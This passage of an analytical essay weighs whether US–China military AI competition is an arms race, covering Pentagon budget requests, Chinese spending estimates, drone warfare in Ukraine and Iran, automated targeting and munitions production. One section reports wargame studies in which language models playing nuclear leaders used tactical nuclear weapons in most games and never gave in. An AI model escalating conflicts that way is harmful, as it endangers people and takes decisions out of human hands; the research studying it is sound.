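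The Pentagon requested $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, according to its *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026). Joint command and control means the networks that link sensors, commanders and weapons across the services. The $58.5 billion is 4 per cent of the total request, but $46 billion of it is for one item, a "sovereign AI arsenal" of computing centres. Without the arsenal, the share falls to 0.9 per cent. That is hardly more than Bloomberg's figure for 2020, even though Bloomberg counted only research and the Pentagon's figure also includes purchases.

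The Pentagon has also requested $54 billion for drones and other autonomous or remotely operated systems, which brings the two requests to almost 8 per cent of the budget. This is an upper limit on the share for AI, because a drone that a pilot flies by remote control may contain very little AI.

Scharre's objection therefore depends on the arsenal and the drones, and Congress has so far funded very little of either. His point about size holds for the Pentagon's current funding, but not for the amount it wants.

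But Wallace's test concerns growth in total military spending, and the American figures for that have changed a great deal since 2021. Pentagon funding rose from $862 billion in fiscal 2025 to $1,009 billion in fiscal 2026, an increase of 17 per cent before inflation, and the 2027 request would add another 44 per cent. Nearly all of the 2026 growth came from a single law, while regular annual funding rose by only about 1 per cent, less than inflation.

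On official figures, China's defence budget has grown by about 7 per cent a year since 2022, which is too slow to meet Wallace's test. His definition of an arms race requires both countries to build up abnormally fast, so one country doing so is not enough. In classic arms races, military spending also took a growing share of national income. The Senate Appropriations Committee calculates in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that even its record bill would come to 3.22 per cent of American GDP, well below the Cold War average.

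Total spending may be the wrong measure, because two countries could race in drones while their overall budgets grew at ordinary rates. Britain and Germany raced in battleships before 1914, and a historian who looked only at their cavalry spending would have missed that race. Scharre did not think the absence of an arms race made the competition safe, and he preferred to call it a security dilemma.

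### What the Pentagon asked for

The headline US request for national defence is $1.5 trillion, 42 per cent more than the year before. The Pentagon would get $1.45 trillion, and the rest would go to other departments, mainly for nuclear warheads.

The AI arsenal is mostly a plan to buy computers. The armed forces now have scattered clusters of AI chips that different offices bought as needed. The Pentagon's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) calls this arrangement inefficient and unaffordable, and Beijing gives a very similar reason for pooling its own scattered data centres. The Pentagon wants large government-owned centres for training models, regional centres near its commands, and computers in shipping containers for use in the field. The rest of the $58.5 billion includes $6.8 billion for putting AI into equipment and office work, $2.2 billion for research, and $2.3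 billion for two command systems, one of them Maven, which helps staff find and choose targets.

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) is a small office that tests drones and the software that coordinates them. Its budget was to rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported that this appeared to be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

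The requested increase is very large but far less than 240-fold, because much of that jump is relabelling. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that the request "consolidates" all the department's unmanned efforts, including training and maintenance, under one office for the first time. The Pentagon had already sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defences against drones in fiscal 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The new request for both is about $74 billion, four and a half times as much. The Pentagon itself says three times, so it must be starting from a higher figure for 2026.

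The DAWG would also have up to five years to spend the $54.6 billion, with an option to spend it in two. Spread evenly over five years, that is less than $11 billion a year, so it is a mistake to compare the full amount with a single year of Chinese spending.

Nor would most of the money pay for machines that make decisions. The Pentagon divides $53.6 billion of it as follows:

| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
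|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems for air, land and sea | 16.9 |
| Defending bases and other sites against drones | 14.4 |
| Supplying autonomous forces under attack | 13.5 |
| Software that lets drones work together | 4.5 |
| Training, exercises and personnel | 4.3 |

Software, the part closest to AI, accounts for about 8 per cent. More than a quarter would go on defences against drones. Richardson's model treats spending on drones and spending on defences against them the same way, but a rival deciding how to respond would probably distinguish between them.

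### What Congress has provided

A president's budget is only a request. Congress normally provides the money through annual appropriations bills, which need some support from both parties in the Senate. The administration sought $1.1 trillion of its request through these bills and hoped to get the other $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a bare majority of the Senate pass certain spending laws. Money provided through reconciliation does not recur in the next year's budget. The $350 billion included all the money for the AI arsenal and all but about $1 billion of the DAWG's budget.

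The reconciliation bill has not passed. In October Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, still called $350 billion a minimum and said about $50 billion of it was for autonomous and robotic systems. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026) reports that by then the House had agreed only to a budget outline with $60 billion for defence, mostly to replace munitions and pay for current conflicts, and the Senate had stalled. In November the Democrats won both chambers. Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* reports that on 5 December Russell Vought, the White House budget director, said reconciliation was no longer the path for next year and the administration was looking at "different vehicles".

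The annual bills are unfinished too. The government is running on a stopgap law that keeps spending largely at 2026 levels until 11 December, as the law firm Akin explains in *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). The DAWG's money, as of early December, stands like this:

| Stage | Amount for the DAWG |
|---|---|
| Received for fiscal 2026 | $225.9 million |
| Requested for fiscal 2027 | $54.6 billion |
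| House committee's bill, June 2026 | $1 billion |
| Senate committee's bill, November 2026 | $3 billion in additional money |
| Full-year funding enacted for fiscal 2027 | None |

The House figure comes from Insinna (2026), *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*, and the Senate figure from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. If the final law gave the DAWG $3 billion, its budget would still be 13 times what it was a year earlier. Congress is willing to spend much more on drones than before, but so far much less than the administration proposed.

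Congress may not settle the matter for months. Joe Courtney, a Democratic congressman, expects another stopgap spending bill to run into March, with exceptions that let some defence programmes grow. The White House has sent Congress its own list of exceptions. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) highlights those for submarines, munitions, a new battleship and missile defence, but none for drones, which suggests that drones are not the administration's most urgent answer to China.

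Many of the Republicans who control the spending committees also dislike one-off funding. House appropriators called it "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Their Senate colleagues moved $69 billion from the one-off request into their regular bill, arguing that companies won't build factories on the basis of funding that may not be repeated. They also pointed out that almost a year after Congress provided the 2025 reconciliation money, the Pentagon had committed only half of it to contracts and other obligations.

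The request matters for the race argument because Chinese officials can read it too. If they plan against a US force funded at $54.6 billion and the Pentagon receives $1 billion or $3 billion, they will be reacting to a force that doesn't exist. They may be too well informed to make that mistake.

### What China spends

China's government publishes no itemised request like the Pentagon's. It announces a single defence total each March and gives no figure for military AI, so outsiders have to estimate that spending.

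The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China's real military spending was 40 to 90 per cent higher than the announced budget, which leaves out some research and other costs. Converting yuan into dollars at the market rate also understates what the military can buy, because soldiers, engineers and small drones cost much less in China than in the United States. Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, adjusted for both problems and estimated that China spent $711 billion in 2022, about three times the official figure. Adjusting for lower prices is reasonable for wages but overstates spending on things like advanced chips, which China often cannot buy and gets no discount on when it can.

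These disputes concern the level of spending more than its growth. If the announced budget always leaves out the same fraction of spending, the 7 per cent growth rate is still right. The rate would be too low if China were moving a larger share of its spending outside the announced budget each year. For AI that is quite possible, since much of the work happens in companies and universities.

The best-known estimate of Chinese spending on military AI comes from Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of CSET. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) examined some 66,000 purchasing records that the PLA had published in 2020, found 343 contracts for AI equipment, and estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The method is sound for what it covers, but the PLA does not publish its secret contracts, which presumably include the most important weapons, and the records are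 now six years old. An earlier CSET estimate, for Chinese military research on AI in 2018, ranged from $0.3 billion to $2.7 billion, which is too wide to do much more than rule out very large numbers.

China's civilian AI funds are bigger and easier to see, but their totals are easy to misread. In 2024 the government set up the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). A national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) followed in January 2025. The chip fund is one of the AI fund's main backers, so adding the two together counts some of the money twice. Both funds will invest over many years, while the Pentagon's $58.5 billion appears in a single year's request.

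China also invests through guidance funds, which are state-backed funds that try to attract private money as well. Their announced sizes are targets, and another CSET study found that by early 2020 officials had raised less than half of the 11 trillion yuan they were aiming for. Martin Beraja and colleagues, in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), used company records to measure what government funds had actually invested. They found about $900 billion between 2000 and 2023, of which roughly a fifth went to AI firms. The AI firms' share averages around $8 billion a year. That figure includes any money the firms spent on work other than AI, and the state may recover some of it because the funds bought shares.

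The available estimates put China's state spending on AI in the billions or low tens of billions of dollars a year, with the military part smaller and much less certain. They neither support nor rule out the claim that Beijing is outspending Washington on military AI.

### State money beside private money

Companies spend far more on AI than governments do, at least in the United States. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. Those figures mostly count investors' money going into AI firms and exclude what the largest companies spend on their own data centres. In February 2026 Amazon said it expected to make about $200 billion in capital investments that year. Not all of that is for AI, but it is more than four times the cost of the Pentagon's arsenal. Alibaba, one of China's biggest AI investors, had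 promised 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years.

Comparing only government spending makes China look stronger than it is, because American companies pay for most of what the Chinese government has to subsidise. The Pentagon can then buy what those companies produce.

It would be a mistake, though, to count Amazon's data centres as American spending in an arms race. Scharre noted in 2021 that including private money would weaken the case for calling the competition an arms race, since most of that money does not go into weapons. Amazon is mainly responding to Microsoft and Google, so in Richardson's terms its spending belongs in g, although China's military may react to the data centres regardless of why Amazon built them.

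### The parade and the factory

One sequence of events does look like a reaction. On 3 September 2025 China marked 80 years since the end of the Second World War with a military parade in Beijing. It included uncrewed jets designed to fly into battle beside piloted fighters, large underwater drones and four-legged robots. The parade alarmed American officials. In March 2026 the weapons maker Anduril started production ahead of schedule at its new factory in Ohio, which will make Fury, an uncrewed jet similar to those in the parade.

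The dates weaken this story considerably. The US Air Force chose Anduril and its competitor General Atomics to develop such jets in April 2024. Anduril announced the Ohio factory in January 2025, eight months before the parade, and planned to start production there in July 2026. The parade can explain at most the four months between March and July. Anduril also had a commercial reason to hurry, because the Air Force was due to decide which company's jet to buy in quantity, and a working production line helps win such an order.

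A parade is also poor evidence of the military capabilities a rival might need to react to. Spectators can see an aircraft's shape, but not how many China has, how well it flies, or how much it can do without a remote pilot. China chooses what to display and knows that foreign analysts will study the photographs. If it wanted to impress Washington, American alarm shows that the parade worked but is little evidence of what the aircraft can do.

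Earlier US decisions make a better case for a reaction to China. The Air Force officials who started the uncrewed jet programme named China as the threat they were planning for, years before the parade. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field large numbers of cheap drones, explicitly to counter China (Defense One, 2026). It later folded Replicator into the DAWG.

The influence has also run the other way. Elsa Kania, in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), traced the PLA's interest in AI partly to its close study of American military plans from the mid-2010s. In 2019, China displayed an uncrewed stealth aircraft in a parade, and an American jet designed to accompany piloted fighters made its first flight. Each side has been watching the other for about a decade, which is enough to conclude that k is above zero but doesn't show how large it is. The history looks much more like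 two states running slow programmes while watching each other than like either one opening factories because of what the other displayed.

### Why the drone budget grew

Officials mostly justified the Pentagon's drone request by citing recent conflicts rather than China. This suggests that the request was not mainly a reaction to China, since China is the most persuasive reason they could give Congress. The Pentagon's budget documents attribute the plan to buy small attack drones in bulk to "lessons learned from recent conflicts". Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, presenting the request in April, told DefenseScoop that the armed forces had to learn from Ukraine's ability to fight drones with drones cheaply and at scale. Ken Calvert, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on defence spending, also cited recent conflicts.

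The war with Iran added to the pressure. Benjamin Jensen of the think tank CSIS told Task & Purpose that Iranian drones costing about $100,000 had destroyed radars worth millions. The Associated Press' *US military pushes for boost in 2027 spending on drones* (2026) linked the drone request to the war in its headline. The administration has separately asked for $67 billion for the war, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

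The timing also supports this explanation. Trump signed an executive order on "drone dominance" in June 2025, and Hegseth issued a memorandum on the same subject in July, both before the parade in Beijing. Hegseth noted in the memorandum that drones were causing most of that year's casualties in Ukraine.

The planned purchases suggest a more mixed motive. Protecting more than 250 sites against drones and buying small one-way attack drones in bulk reflect lessons from Ukraine and the Middle East. The $13.5 billion for supplies is harder to explain that way, because it would pay for thousands of container-sized platforms and a network that can move them under attack without using military ships or aircraft. That seems more like preparation for a war across the western Pacific, where the distances are enormous and the likely enemy is China. The Pentagon also lists deterring China as one of the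 four main lines of its defence strategy.

The spending has domestic motives as well. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, told reporters at the April briefing that the whole budget could generate more than 800,000 American jobs. Wallace would have excluded any growth from such motives.

The AI arsenal fits the race argument better than the drones do. A Pentagon official defended the plan for new supercomputers to DefenseScoop by citing the White House's AI Action Plan. The Pentagon also wants $500 million for showcase AI projects because, it says, it needs to "stay ahead of our adversaries". No recent war has shown that an army needs its own $46 billion of data centres, so the case for them depends more on rivalry than the case for drones does.

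On this evidence, the wars in Ukraine and Iran explain most of the sudden growth in the drone request, and China explains why the Pentagon had a drone programme ready to expand. Both armies have watched the same wars, so some of the similarity between their plans probably comes from those wars and not from either copying the other. Even so, Richardson's table shows that if k is well above zero, China will still respond to an American build-up that began because of Ukraine.

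It is too early to see a Chinese reaction to the Pentagon's budget request. China's Five-Year Plan, which orders the fast-tracking of unmanned forces, can't be one, because China adopted it in March 2026, a month before the Pentagon published the request. The first useful sign will come in March 2027, when Beijing announces its next defence budget. Growth well above the usual 7 per cent would suggest that China had reacted, although Congress may by then have declined to fund the drones in the request.

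## Why faster automation is said to win wars

According to premise 2, faster automation brings power that the slower side cannot offset. The best evidence on the military half of this premise comes from the wars in Ukraine and Iran, which officials also cite when they ask for drones. Supporters argue that a force that decides sooner can strike before its enemy moves, that cheap machines can exhaust expensive defences, and that a self-steering drone keeps working after jamming cuts it off from its pilot. All three effects are real, but some depend on AI much more than others.

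### Deciding sooner

To hit a target, an army has to find it, identify it, choose a weapon, get approval, fire and check the result. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain. If one side can finish it before the target leaves, the other side has to keep moving its launchers and headquarters, so it fires less and its commanders work from outdated reports. On this reasoning, any pause for human approval gives the target time to leave.

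How much the pause matters depends on how long the target stays put. If missile launchers drive off at random, after 30 minutes on average, the chance that one is still there T minutes after someone spots it is e^(−T/30).

| Time from sighting to strike | Chance the launcher is still there |
|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 14% |
| 10 minutes | 72% |
| 8 minutes | 77% |

Cutting the chain from an hour to ten minutes adds 58 percentage points. If human approval takes two of those ten minutes, removing it adds only five more. A two-minute pause makes no difference when the target is a factory, but it rules out any defence against a missile that will land within a minute.

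The strongest recent figures concern Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software. American forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times as many as they could have struck before they had it, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army corps with about 20 people choosing targets matched a cell of more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Drew Cukor, who ran Project Maven when it began, said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Maven therefore seems to save work mostly in data collection. People still check the software's labels and order the strikes.

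*Ukraine's Drone War*, by Can Kasapoğlu, goes further and describes the fighting there as a battle at machine speed. But an army can hit more targets without winning. The American campaign against Iran slowed to between 300 and 500 targets a day after three weeks, Al-Monitor (2026) reports. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. These included 1,450 industrial targets, which are mostly immobile. Yet American intelligence estimates that Iran has 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in UNIAN's *Іран потай від Трампа накопичив тисячі ракет, і не без допомоги Росії*. Iran has been rebuilding its stock, largely from components stored before the war.

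The first day's targets also included a school in a building that had once been part of a military complex. Critics blame overreliance on AI for errors in the campaign. An out-of-date file could mislead a human planner just as easily, but a planner with fewer targets to review has more time to notice the error.

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs two Ukrainian drone companies, argues for taking people out of the decision chain. In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), he says that machines decide in microseconds while human control takes "minutes, hours and sometimes days", so a side that refuses to use AI for decisions has lost. Azhnyuk has a commercial interest in this argument, and his own drones still leave the choice of target to a pilot, who makes it in moments. Delays of hours or days come from finding the target and getting orders, and an army can shorten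 both without letting the machine choose the target.

### Exhausting the defence

An attacker with many cheap drones forces the defender to stop each one or accept the damage. If each interception costs more than the drone, the defender tends to run short of money or missiles first, and the attacker's better weapons then get through.

In March 2026, Iran attacked the Gulf states with drones that were far cheaper to launch than to shoot down. Drones made up 71 per cent of its recorded strikes from 1 to 8 March, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf*, and the United Arab Emirates alone detected 1,422 of them. Analysts usually estimate that a Shahed, Iran's standard attack drone, costs $20,000 to $50,000, while a Patriot interceptor missile costs about $4 million. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told Semafor that the Emirates were spending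 $20 to $28 for every dollar Iran spent on drones. She later estimated the ratio at ten to one or more, according to Hvylya, citing the Financial Times.

The evidence is weaker for another claim supporters often make, that cheap drones drained America's stock of Patriot missiles. The United States used nearly two-thirds of its Patriots in less than six months of war, leaving between 759 and 827, according to CSIS estimates reported by Korte (2026). But the United States and its partners used them mainly against ballistic missiles. Gulf air forces sent fighter jets after the drones and fired Patriots at them only when everything else had failed, according to The Irish Times' *‘It’s not sustainable’* (2026). The defence also did not collapse, and by the ceasefire of 8 April the Emirates had intercepted 2,256 drones and 537 ballistic missiles, according to official figures cited by the Elrom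 Center at Tel Aviv University.

This campaign is good evidence for the value of cheap weapons but poor evidence for the value of AI, because a basic Shahed flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch. Autonomy would let an army use more drones mainly by reducing the number of pilots it needs. That matters a great deal to Ukraine, whose frontline units are at 50 to 60 per cent of their intended strength, according to The Cipher Brief.

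Ukraine's answer to Russian Shaheds was also cheap and mostly piloted by people. A typical interceptor drone costs about $2,300 (The Kyiv Independent, *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*, 2026), and Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council gives a success rate above 60 per cent. That works out at less than $4,000 for each drone destroyed, so the defender now has the cheaper weapon. By February 2026, interceptors accounted for about 30 per cent of the drones Ukraine destroyed, according to an air force commander (Romanenko, *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*, 2026).

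AI did very little of this work. In a June New York Times article reposted by JL (2026), Maria Varenikova counted only dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shaheds since November. Interceptors destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones of all types in May alone, according to *How the battle for Ukraine’s skies changed in 2026*.

Russia then switched to jet-powered drones, which reach 500 to 600 kilometres an hour, compared with about 185 for the propeller type. It launched around 350 in June and 1,500 in July. The table shows the contest through the year, based on the August report, UA.NEWS's *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*, and The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (2026).

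| Period in 2026 | Propeller drones stopped | Jet drones stopped |
|---|---|---|
| May | About 95% | Few in use |
| September | No figure | About 55% |
| 22–28 November | 91%, including decoys | 77% |
| 6 December, commander's statement | 95–100% | At least 80% |

These are Ukrainian official figures, and Ukraine has reasons to make its defences look good, but a government inventing them would be unlikely to publish a figure as low as 55 per cent. They show an advantage that lasted a few months before the other side found a way to counter it. But jet drones cost more, and the total number of drones Russia launched fell from nearly 7,500 in May to under 5,000 in July. Ukraine now relies on F-16 fighters for 40 per cent of the jet drones it shoots down, and it is short of missiles for those fighters.

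### Flying on after the signal fails

Most small attack drones depend on radio to send video to the pilot and receive steering commands. Jammers drown out both signals with noise. The enemy puts jammers around what it wants to protect, so a drone often loses contact on its final approach and misses. An official said in remarks carried by The Christian Science Monitor that by mid-2024 most Ukrainian units were hitting only 30 to 50 per cent of their targets, and some new pilots were hitting 10 per cent.

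AI helps most clearly when a drone loses its link to the pilot or its satellite navigation. With "last-mile targeting", the pilot selects an object on the screen while the link still works, and a small computer on the drone keeps that object in view and flies towards it. In a test that NPR's reporters watched near Kyiv, the pilot locked on to a moving car and let go of the control stick, and the drone flew to the car on its own. The software takes over for the last 500 metres. On longer flights, when jamming blocks satellite navigation, a drone can find its position by comparing the roads and rivers below with stored satellite images (Euromaidan Press, 2026).

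Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, estimated in early 2025 that drones with this guidance were three or four times as likely to hit as piloted ones, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Azhnyuk reports that the hit rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent in one brigade that used his modules, which cost about $70 each. He calls that result preliminary, and other brigades may not match it. Use in the field has since grown greatly. A defence source told Janes that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets, attack drones with a range of over 200 kilometres, in the three months to September 2026, and that AI guided most of the strikes. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, considers the jamming problem largely solved and thinks such strikes on Russian supply convoys may prove decisive.

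A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Brigade told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting, which his unit had tested, was "still raw" and handled moving vehicles badly. He expected more use of drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect. The cable limits where a drone can fly, but it gets round jamming without autonomy, because the pilot stays in control to the end.

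A drone with last-mile targeting isn't an autonomous weapon, because the pilot has chosen the target. The Hornet may be an autonomous weapon, since Janes says its optical system can detect, track and engage targets autonomously.

Choosing a target is much harder for software than steering a drone. Ukraine's recognition systems learned largely from footage shot by cheap analogue cameras. Bondar says in The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* that the systems can tell a tank from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. In one test, light rain blurred a drone's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes before it recovered. UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) reports that the analyst Rob Lee told the BBC that Russia's automatic target recognition also still makes a significant number of errors,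 though Russia already uses AI-equipped drones against Kyiv and Zaporizhzhia.

Russia's willingness to use drones that may hit the wrong targets is a problem for critics of the race argument, because an army less concerned about whom it hits can hand targeting over to machines sooner. But a more careful army gains little by copying Russia, since those mistakes also waste explosives.

### The years it takes to reorganise

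Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much each unit costs and how far an organisation has to change to use it. Britain's navy pioneered the aircraft carrier but long used it mainly to support its battleships. The American and Japanese navies used it more effectively because they reorganised around it. Costly innovations favour rich states, while cheap ones that require a lot of reorganisation can favour newer forces, which have fewer habits and careers to protect.

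Small drones are cheap, but armies must reorganise heavily to use them. Ukraine, with its survival at stake, did so quickly. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says these drones account for 95 per cent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). The Pentagon has been slower. It founded Project Maven in 2017 but did not decide until March 2026 to make the software a permanent programme with its own place in the budget. In April 2025 congressional auditors found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide the wider command network that Maven is meant to serve.

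Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, similarly called the US–China contest an "adoption competition" in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He meant that finding the best uses of a technology matters more than getting it first or having the best version.

Even a lead in adoption shrinks when the enemy is learning too. Russia tests available AI tools in combat and spreads what works across its forces, according to Small Wars Journal's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026). Russia and Ukraine have both automated as fast as they could for nearly five years, and neither has won. Scharre notes that drones seem to have made the front more static, because each side can see the other gathering troops for an assault.

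The best military case for the race argument is that Ukraine would probably have lost without its drones. This case is strongest for tools already proven in combat, such as interceptors and last-mile guidance. It gives much less reason to rush out an untested system because China may be building one.

### When machines answer machines

Speed creates a danger that has not yet been tested in either war. Suppose two rivals let software return fire without human approval. A faulty sensor reports an attack, so one side's system fires, and the other side's system detects a real attack and fires back. By the time an officer looks at the screen, the false alarm no longer matters because both sides have real attacks to respond to.

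In 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, had time to question a warning that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five, and did not report it as an attack. Scharre doubts that software would do the same, since AI often fails outside the conditions in its training data and nobody has a set of real surprise attacks to train it on. The Soviet Union once built a computer system to predict an American attack, but KGB officers, whose bosses rewarded them for sending reports, filled it with false ones.

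Scharre calls the automated version a "flash war", after the stock-market flash crash of 6 May 2010. American regulators reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. An investment firm set a program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock futures at a rate of 9 per cent of trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought the futures and passed them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, most of it within minutes. An automatic five-second pause on the Chicago futures exchange interrupted this cycle, and prices had mostly recovered within half an hour.

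The comparison with automated trading is right about the feedback loop, in which each program reacted sensibly to the others but the combined result was absurd. It fails on how the damage is contained, because an exchange can halt everyone's trading at once and cancel the worst trades afterwards, while no one can halt two armies or undo the sinking of a ship. Enemies also try to deceive each other's sensors. In one way the comparison overstates the danger, since missiles and ships take minutes or days to arrive and armies run out of ammunition, which gives people time to step in. Scharre thinks cyberwarfare, which has no such delays, will see the fastest and most dangerous adoption of AI.

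To study escalation, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Each turn, the models chose from actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, and no model ever gave in. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became far more aggressive in those with a deadline.

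Jensen, Reynolds, Atalan and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, gave seven models 400 crisis scenarios written by experts. The models differed widely in how forceful their advice was, so a government that relied on one would have trouble predicting a rival that relied on another. Many of the models also recommended more forceful action to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia.

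These studies are a good reason not to put a chatbot in charge of a crisis, though no government says it plans to. They are weak evidence about flash wars, because the models role-played in writing and took turns, so neither side gained by answering first. For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), an older but more relevant study, Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the research institute RAND had human experts play out a crisis in Asia with forces that included autonomous systems. They found that the speed of those systems led to escalation the players had not intended. This was a single game, so it shows only that the danger is plausible.

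### Which automation the evidence favours

Evidence from the wars of 2025 and 2026 supports automating the collection and sorting of intelligence, as long as people have time to check the results. It also supports automated guidance that takes a drone to a target its pilot has chosen. Both uses bring large gains while a person still decides what to hit.

There is also a good case for letting machines shoot down incoming missiles and drones, because seconds count and the targets have nobody on board. American warships have had an automatic mode for this since the 1980s. The main danger is to crewed aircraft. Patriot batteries hit friendly aircraft in 2003, and in March 2026 Kuwait's air defences shot down three American F-15Es by mistake while many drones and missiles were in the air. These systems need a reliable way to recognise their own side and someone who can switch them off.

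The evidence is much weaker for letting software pick out people to attack, because the software can't yet tell who they are. It is weakest for automatic retaliation. A country whose forces can survive a first strike can retaliate an hour later, so it loses little by having someone check whether the attack was real.

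## Why factories are drawn into the argument

Factories come into the arms-race argument because the wars in Ukraine and Iran used up weapons much faster than factories could replace them. A long war empties stockpiles, so the advantage passes to the side that can keep making weapons. Arms makers get many of their parts, machine tools and skilled workers from civilian industry, and automated industry can produce more with fewer people. On this reasoning, the number of robots in a country's car plants affects its national security.

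There is good evidence that wars empty stockpiles and that a large civilian industry helps refill them, but much less that a shortage of robots is what holds back arms production today.

### Why missiles take years to replace

American forces fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles in 39 days of war with Iran. *Iran war heats up while US weapon stocks remain depleted* (Winkie, 2026) reports that the Pentagon was receiving about 15 new ones a month in July. At the campaign's rate of fire, a month's deliveries would last about 14 hours. *The U.S. Munitions Crisis* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) notes reports that a lack of interceptors led Trump to call off a major attack on Iran in July. In *America's Munitions Mess Is Even Worse Than You Think*, MacLean (2026) argues that American stocks were too small to deter China even before the war, and that wars expected to be short tend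 to run long.

Mark Cancian and Chris Park, in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, blame the slow recovery on small past orders and long lead times. They do not mention automation. Their figures show how much the orders matter:

| Missile | Average US purchases a year over the past decade | When stocks return to their prewar level |
|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk | 86 | Late 2030 |
| Patriot | 225 | After May 2029, when large new orders start to arrive |
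| JASSM, a cruise missile launched from aircraft | Nearly 500 | Within about a year |

American forces also fired more than 1,100 JASSMs at Iran. The Air Force can replace them quickly because the production line was already running at full speed after two decades of large purchases.

Most other production lines had little spare capacity. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* traces this to the 1990s, when the number of main aerospace and defence contractors fell from 51 to 5 and the remaining firms organised for efficient peacetime production. A factory that can double its output in an emergency has to stand partly idle the rest of the time, and somebody has to pay for the idle capacity whether people or robots work there.

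Robots could still help, since Cancian and Park say that reaching full speed means hiring more workers as well as clearing supply bottlenecks. But a manufacturer needs large orders to justify buying them. Suppose a robot cell costs $600,000 and saves $500 of labour on each missile. It pays for itself after 1,200 missiles, which takes about 14 years at 86 missiles a year and a little over one year at 1,000.

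Larger orders are coming if Congress funds them. Raytheon wants to be able to make more than 1,000 Tomahawks a year, up from fewer than 200. According to Semafor's *US stockpiles of missiles, interceptors dwindle*, arms makers are also using components from the fracking, car and pharmaceutical industries to shorten their timetables, which supports the claim that civilian industry matters in war. But the 785 Tomahawks that the Navy requested for fiscal 2027 would not start to arrive until March 2030.

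### Ships and drones

Shipbuilding is the clearest case of civilian industry becoming military power. Chinese yards completed 56 per cent of the world's new tonnage in 2025, according to government figures in Asia News Network's *China retains spot as largest shipbuilder* (2026). That tonnage measures how much cargo a ship can carry, so it favours countries that build large, simple ships. When the OECD (2026) adjusts for the work each type of ship takes, China's share of deliveries has been around half since 2023, while the European Union's has fallen from over 20 per cent in 2000 to 4 or 5 per cent.

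The United States barely competes in commercial shipbuilding. In 2024 China's largest state shipbuilder alone built more commercial tonnage than American yards have built since the Second World War, according to CSIS's *China Dominates the Shipbuilding Industry*. Foreign companies buy three-quarters of the ships built at Chinese yards that do both civilian and naval work. The Maritime Executive's *China Continued Shipbuilding Dominance in 2025 Raking in Most Orders* (2026) notes that these orders help pay for the navy, because the same trained workers build warships in the same docks.

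State support, a full order book and a large trained workforce explain China's lead in shipbuilding better than robots do. South Korea has many more robots per factory worker than China but builds fewer ships, although most of its robots are in electronics and car plants.

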